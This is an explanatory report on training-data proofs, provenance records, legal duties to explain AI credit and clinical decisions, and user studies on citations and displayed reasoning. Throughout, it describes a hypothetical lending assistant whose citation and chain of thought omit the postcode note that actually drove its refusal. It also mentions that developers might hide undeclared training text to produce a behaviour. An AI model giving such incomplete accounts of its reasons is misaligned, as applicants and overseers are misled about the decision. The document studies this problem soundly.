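Proofs of training data are meant to show an outsider that a developer trained a model on the dataset the developer supplied. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that developers save copies of the model at intervals during training and give them to a verifier, along with the data and the training code. The verifier can repeat short stretches of training to see whether one copy leads to the next. The verifier can also test how well each copy predicts the data it was supposedly just trained on, because a model tends to predict text slightly better soon after training on it. If a copy shows no such improvement, the developer may have used different data.

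This takes much less computation than repeating the whole training run, but the developer has to show the verifier its training data, which is usually secret. A developer might also be able to hide a small amount of undeclared text, which could matter if that text was included to produce a particular behaviour. Even a perfect proof would only connect the model to its training data as a whole. To find out which documents made a refusal more likely, the auditor would still need the influence methods described earlier, which are prone to error.

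The table shows what each type of record or proof can establish about the lending assistant's recommendation, assuming the signatures are valid and the bank has kept its keys safe.

| Record or proof | Lineage | Access | Support | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset metadata (Data & Trust Alliance, OASIS) | As the supplier declared it | No | No | No |
| PROV record | For the steps somebody recorded | Yes, through "used" | No | Only if somebody adds the result of a test |
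| Content credentials | For one file, as its signers declared it | No | No | No |
| Bill of materials (SPDX, CycloneDX) | Declared parts and datasets of the model | No | No | No |
| Signed model files | Who released the model, and that its files are unchanged | No | No | No |
| AI system log | For the events it covers | For the events it covers | No | No |
| Hashes, signatures and append-only logs | Reveal later changes to a lineage record | Reveal later changes to an access record | No | No |
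| Secure hardware or zero-knowledge proof | From model and input to output | Yes, for the input as a whole | No | No, but can verify the runs in a removal test |
| Proof of training data | From the dataset to the model | Yes, during training | No | No, for any particular document |

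## What does the law require to be shown?

A signed log of the lending assistant's run might satisfy one law and be irrelevant to another. Some laws require logs that only the company and a regulator may ever read. Others require general information about the system, a basis for a recommendation that a professional can check, or the actual reasons for one decision.

| Law | What it requires | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
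|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs | The company, and regulators on request | From 2 December 2027 for lending |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Information for interpreting the output | The bank | From 2 December 2027 for lending |
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Summary of training content | The public | In force since August 2025 for new models |
| California's AB 2013 | Summary of training datasets | The public | In force since January 2026 |
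| Colorado's amended AI law | Data that AI used to refuse a loan | The customer | From 1 January 2027 |
| US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | A reviewable basis, as a condition of exemption | The clinician | In force, with guidance revised in January 2026 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific principal reasons | The applicant | In force |
| EU GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied | The person affected | In force |
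| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | In force since August 2026, but of doubtful use so far |

### Logs and general information

The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, such systems must automatically record events that help identify risks, monitor the product after sale and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. It does not specify whether a lending system must log each record it retrieves. The assistant's saved chain of thought could add to the log but not replace it, because a chain of thought is only a self-report.

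Article 13 concerns the bank rather than the applicant. It requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). A supplier relying on a panel of reasoning to meet this requirement would at least need to add a warning, because a loan officer who takes that text as the cause of the recommendation has misinterpreted the output.

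Neither article applies to lending yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the National Law Review, the deadline for credit assessment moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The deadline for AI in medical devices is August 2028. A private company's system that is on the market before its deadline is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank that installs an assistant now and keeps the same design may never have to comply.

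Article 53(1)(d) already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using an official template. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2025 as the starting date for this part of the Act. Models already on the market then have until August 2027. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it.

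Both summaries describe a whole model, so neither would explain why a particular applicant was refused. The assistant's citations and reasoning could not serve as such a summary because they concern a single request.

Colorado's law will focus more on the individual case. Crosman explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has since adopted rules that also cover both activities. If "used" means everything in the context, the bank would have to show the applicant all five records, including the postcode note, so a citation list naming only record 3 would be insufficient. The full list would still not tell the applicant which record mattered.

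### A basis that a clinician can review

American law exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that doesn't meet this condition is regulated as a medical device.

Suppose an assistant recommends a lower dose of a drug because a patient's kidneys work poorly, and cites a treatment guideline. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends giving the clinician a plain-language description of the software's logic and the data behind it, along with the relevant facts about the patient and any important gaps. A list of citations alone would therefore probably not be enough, but quoting the guideline passage beside the patient's test result would come much closer. In its January 2026 revision, the FDA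 also relaxed its position on software that offers a single recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The clinician's review mainly tests whether the evidence supports the recommendation. The model may have chosen the lower dose because of the patient's age and then found a guideline that fits, but the clinician can still check whether the guideline justifies the dose. A chain of thought could help in the same way as a colleague's argument, whether or not it describes the model's computation. This makes sense for patient safety, because good advice is good however the model reached it. But when two treatments are both defensible, the clinician could confirm that the evidence supports the recommended one and never learn that something irrelevant in the file led the model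 to choose it over the other.

"Basis" could be read to mean whatever actually produced the recommendation, and the FDA's request for a description of the logic gives this reading some support. But for a large language model, a developer can describe that logic only in general terms.

### The actual reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, set a stricter test for American lenders. An applicant who is refused credit is entitled to the specific principal reasons. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that citing "internal standards" or a failed score is too vague. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out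 a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant might not see why it is relevant.

The regulation also comes with sample forms that list common reasons. According to the copy on CustomsMobile, ticking the closest reason is not enough if the lender used a different factor. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

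The duty has limits. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The commentary also accepts several ways of choosing the reasons from a score. Two of them compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, but they use different averages. With invented numbers, they can disagree:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
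|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 20 | 35 | 60 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 30 | 35 |

The applicant is 15 points short on repayment history and 20 short on residence compared with people who just passed, so residence ranks first. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 40 and 25, so repayment history ranks first. The law allows either answer. Choosing the comparison group is similar to choosing between replacing a record and deleting it.

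A language model assigns no points to factors, so the bank would need another way to find the principal reasons, such as replacing each record in turn. It cannot find them from the assistant's citation and chain of thought, because models' explanations often omit influences, as the assistant's omitted the postcode note. If the assistant's output were the bank's decision, a letter that mentioned only the missed payments would very probably break the rule, even though the missed payments are real and the citation is correct.

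When a loan officer makes the decision, the commentary requires reasons based on the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". An officer who studies the file and refuses because of the missed payments can truthfully give that reason. But if the officer accepts every recommendation, they have reviewed very little, and the real reasons are more likely to be the assistant's factors. The commentary has rules for systems that combine scoring with human judgement, but it does not address recommendations that shape that judgement.

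A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, also requires lenders to disclose when they relied on information from outside their own files and the application. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that a borrower denied credit because of rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained that history. Record 3 came from the bank's own payment system. If the same facts had come from a credit agency, the applicant would have had further rights.

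### What happened to the guidance on AI lending

The CFPB had published two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. Under the first, from 2022, complexity did not excuse a lender for using a "black box" algorithm that prevented it from accurately identifying the specific reasons, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2023). In the second, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB warned that the sample forms protect a lender only if the reasons chosen are the specific and principal ones. It also asked for more detail than a broad label such as "purchasing history".

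Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, objected that the second circular conflicted with existing law and created uncertainty. Their objection is reasonable as applied to the circular's demand for detail, since the official commentary accepts short labels and doesn't require an explanation of how a factor counted. It is much weaker as applied to the demand for accuracy, because the commentary itself requires accuracy.

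The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the Bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would reduce enforcement. Lenders therefore face less pressure from the CFPB, but they must still give accurate reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require it. The Bureau has since cut back other parts of the regulation, and two organisations sued over those changes in October 2026, as Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

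### The procedure actually applied

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading ruling on this phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information Dun & Bradstreet provided suggested she was creditworthy.

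The Court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement. The company must also explain why its real assessment differed from the result it had given her. In effect, the explanation must be understandable and must match, at least in outline, how the company actually made its assessment.

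The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. In the lending case, the bank could describe this influence by telling the applicant that a different area would probably have changed the recommendation. The assistant's citation would point the applicant to the wrong record. Its raw chain of thought might be too long to qualify, and even a short version would satisfy the ruling only if it matched what the system did.

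The law is less settled on how the applicant could check the match. The Austrian court's expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the applicant's value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year. The Court of Justice did not require the company to give her all of this, and it left much of the detail to national courts.

The GDPR right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case, *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank may therefore owe this explanation if its officers nearly always follow the assistant, but may not if they make up their own minds.

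Article 86 of the AI Act could fill that gap, because it covers decisions people make based on a high-risk system's output. It gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, and the postponement did not change that. But the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for systems already on the market also covers the whole Act, not just the postponed articles, so on a literal reading it excludes the bank's current assistant. Whether anyone can use Article 86 before then is a matter of argument.

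Its content is also open to dispute. A bank might claim to have explained the assistant's role by saying that the assistant recommended refusal and an officer agreed. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a European federation of consumer groups, argues that an explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. The applicant could hardly do that without learning about the postcode.

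### Trade secrets and feasibility

Companies object that explanations can expose valuable methods to competitors and help applicants game the system. Elon Musk's AI company xAI made a similar argument about training data when it sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. The objection is stronger against publishing datasets or formulas than against telling one applicant that a postcode mattered, because that reveals little about the rest of the system.

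Under the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, a company that claims information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The lending rules require only the principal reasons, although nobody can give a complete account of why a language model produced an output. With five records, estimating the principal reasons by replacing one record at a time would take about 600 runs, 100 with the full file and 100 with each of the five altered versions. The estimates could miss the effects of overlapping records or of associations the model learned in training.

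A lender that finds this too uncertain can instead have the language model extract facts from the file, such as the number of missed payments, and use a conventional scorecard to make the decision. The principal reasons then come directly from the scorecard's points, and an employee can check each extracted fact against its source. The lender gives up whatever the model might have inferred from the rest of the file, including the postcode note.

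## Do displayed sources and reasoning help people judge a recommendation?

The American exemption for clinical software assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will not rely on the recommendation blindly. A bank makes a similar assumption when it shows citations and reasoning to a loan officer. Researchers test this assumption by giving people correct and incorrect answers with different displays and recording which answers people accept.

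### Trust and appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. A display that raises trust may make people accept more of both kinds, so higher trust is not evidence of better judgement.

Even a rise in correct decisions can hide a problem. Suppose 80 of the lending assistant's 100 recommendations are right and 20 are wrong. With invented numbers:

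| | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 56 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 66 |
| Display | 68 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 72 |

The officer makes more correct decisions with the display but catches 4 errors instead of 10, so it is better to measure the two kinds of reliance separately.

### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, recruited 308 American adults online. Each participant answered eight hard two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw answers from a fictional AI model that was right half the time. Each answer appeared either alone or with a paragraph of supporting details, three links to sources, or both.

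| Display | Accepted correct answers | Accepted incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but people who had them still accepted over two thirds of the wrong answers. That rate was high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not always true of sources in commercial products.

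The best display depends on how often the system is right. In this experiment, sources alone led to slightly more correct final answers than sources with an explanation (52.6% against 51.5%). If the same acceptance rates held for a system that was right 80% of the time, the order would reverse, with 65.1% correct for sources alone and 68.5% for sources with an explanation. The explanation would then make people's final answers more accurate but the system's remaining errors harder to catch.

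Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so the difference may be due to the questions themselves.

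In a separate part of the study, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Many thought its explanations were at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. One participant considered a citation an explanation in itself because it implied that the information came from the cited source.

### Citations unrelated to the answer

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 online volunteers each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, which either matched the answer or came at random from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.7 with no citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five.

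After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, matching citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but chance could easily produce a difference of 0.13 in a study of this size.

Even the matching citations could not have influenced the answers, because the software found them by searching the web for text that ChatGPT had already written. They still made people trust the answers more.

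In a much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-generated search answers on topics such as gun control and vaccines to 4,927 people, a sample representative of American adults. Reference links raised trust, and invented or broken links raised it as much as valid ones. The experiment measured trust and willingness to share the answer, not whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

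In *Search Arena* (2025), users chose between answers from AI search systems. Irrelevant citations counted almost as much in an answer's favour (coefficient 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29).

Specialists may be harder to persuade with citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers judged cited answers to scientific questions. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a set of 169 comparisons, annotators marked answers down if the citations in the text did not match the reference list. They could see that fault without opening a source, so the result does not show that they checked the evidence.

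### Displayed chains of thought

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of displayed reasoning on high school graduates recruited online. The participants judged DeepSeek R1's answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. For each of the five displays, 25 participants judged eight answers each.

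| Display | Accepted correct answers | Accepted incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The full chain of thought raised acceptance only for correct answers, which doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that chains of thought make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. The summary improved both rates, though by less than the arguments for and against, which they describe as the only display to improve both. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so chance could account for differences of about 7 points, including the apparent advantage of showing the arguments for and against.

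Participants also said whether each display helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the chain of thought 56.5%. But the argument was not a record of R1's reasoning, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written it after R1 answered.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in chains of thought about moral situations, each described with a picture and text. They showed each of 800 online workers one example and asked whether the reasoning contained an error.

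| Planted error | Share who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

About 60% of people missed the omissions, even though the researchers had asked them to look for errors. Confident wording such as "clearly" or "without doubt" also made people less likely to report an error.

The lending assistant's failure to mention the postcode is also an omission, and it may be even harder to notice than the planted ones because the argument about missed payments has no visible gap. But both studies of chains of thought used online volunteers. Loan officers might do better because they know the subject, or worse if they have many files to get through.

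### How often people open the sources

People seldom open cited sources in ordinary searches. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary above the usual results. Participants clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits to those pages.

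Pew Research Center, which ran the study, counted clicks only on the first three cited links, so the true rate may be somewhat higher. It reports that 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources, so a lack of sources was rarely the reason people didn't click. Many searches may not have been worth checking.

People check sources more often when they use chatbots in a study. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found the highest rates for ChatGPT, where people hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people hovered over a citation in 9.8% of the answers that had one. Hovering revealed only the web address. In the online experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants opened sources about 26% of the time, compared with 64% in the think-aloud study, where participants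 may have been more careful because a researcher was present.

Surveys can give a different impression. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four British ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This is a self-reported share of people, while the browsing logs give a share of visits, so both figures could be right if many of those people click only occasionally.

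Users can also question an answer in the chat. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. When users responded to an answer with a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of their replies asked for support or disputed the answer. About 32% of the answers in these exchanges appealed to an outside authority such as research or experts, but only 1.3% contained a written web address, although the saved conversations may have lost some links. A user who asks "Are you sure?" gets another self-report from the same model rather than independent evidence.

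People who check an answer's sources tend to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues found lower trust ratings among people who looked at citations. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who opened sources rated the answer's justification 4.6 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for those who did not. People who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it, so neither result shows that checking lowers trust.

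### When checking works

Showing sources may help because checking a recommendation can take much less time than redoing the work. A loan officer might read record 3 in a minute but need half an hour to assess the whole file. When the fictional model was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Opening sources was associated with spending about one more minute per question. Some of the difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open sources.

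Readers are most likely to check a recommendation successfully when there are few sources, the display points to the exact passage, and they have enough expertise and time. Expertise can matter more than the display. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who said they knew the solution judged 80% of answers correctly with no explanation. Those who could not solve the problem judged 47% correctly without an explanation and 59% with the full chain of thought.

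The experiment in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* met most of these conditions. In it, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with up to five source texts. Software had highlighted the relevant sentences in the texts. The physicians had to rate whether each text supported the system's answer before they could keep or change their own.

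The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. The experiment had no group that saw answers without citations, so it does not show how much the citations contributed. Some of the gain may also have come from having a second look at the question.

The researchers also examined cases in which the physician and the system disagreed and one of them was right:

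| Physician's view of the sources | Adopted the system's correct answer | Kept their own correct answer when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the system's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None does | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought a source supported the system's answer, their decisions were better if the system was right and much worse if it was wrong. The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions. The physicians also rated the sources after seeing the system's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have been more likely to call a source supportive. Still, the result suggests that even experts who read the cited text can abandon a correct judgement.

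Earlier research with clinicians suggests the same. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2023 experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In another 2023 study, a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained errors.

### Comparing designs

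Readers given a link to a whole document have to find the relevant part themselves. Highlighting the supporting facts saves time but can make people less critical. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions. They took about 47 seconds per answer when key facts were highlighted in both the question and the answer, compared with 62 seconds without highlighting. With highlighting, they were also better at recognizing correct answers but more likely to accept wrong ones. Exact quotations are not always available either, since the best systems in *Verifiable by Construction* fully supported only about 75% of their claims with them.

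*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a more detailed display, which breaks an answer about research papers into separate claims and matches each with evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model 0.44 standard deviations less than they did with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on its answers did not change significantly. Raising or lowering people's trust does not necessarily improve their decisions.

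Another approach is to direct readers to the statements most likely to be wrong. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) argues that ordinary citations give readers access to sources without showing them where to look for problems. Simple colour coding may be too imprecise for this. When Li and Aral marked passages to show where the AI had high or low confidence, people trusted the answer less, even if some passages were marked as high confidence.

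The results for contradictory explanations and for arguments on both sides make showing conflicting evidence promising, but neither result is strong. The lending assistant could list the applicant's steady income beside the missed payments, which would help the officer judge whether refusal is reasonable. However, the model would write both arguments, and both could omit the postcode.

These experiments mostly tested whether people could recognize a correct answer or an error in the reasoning, or how much they trusted what they saw. None tested a display of how the answer changes when a source is removed. For the invented loan application, such a display could read "Without record 5, the assistant recommends refusal in 35% of runs instead of 90%." Unlike a citation or an argument, this would alert the officer to the postcode's effect. But producing the figures would take many runs for each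 application, and overlapping records could still make them misleading. The bank would also need to test whether officers understood the figures and made better decisions with them.
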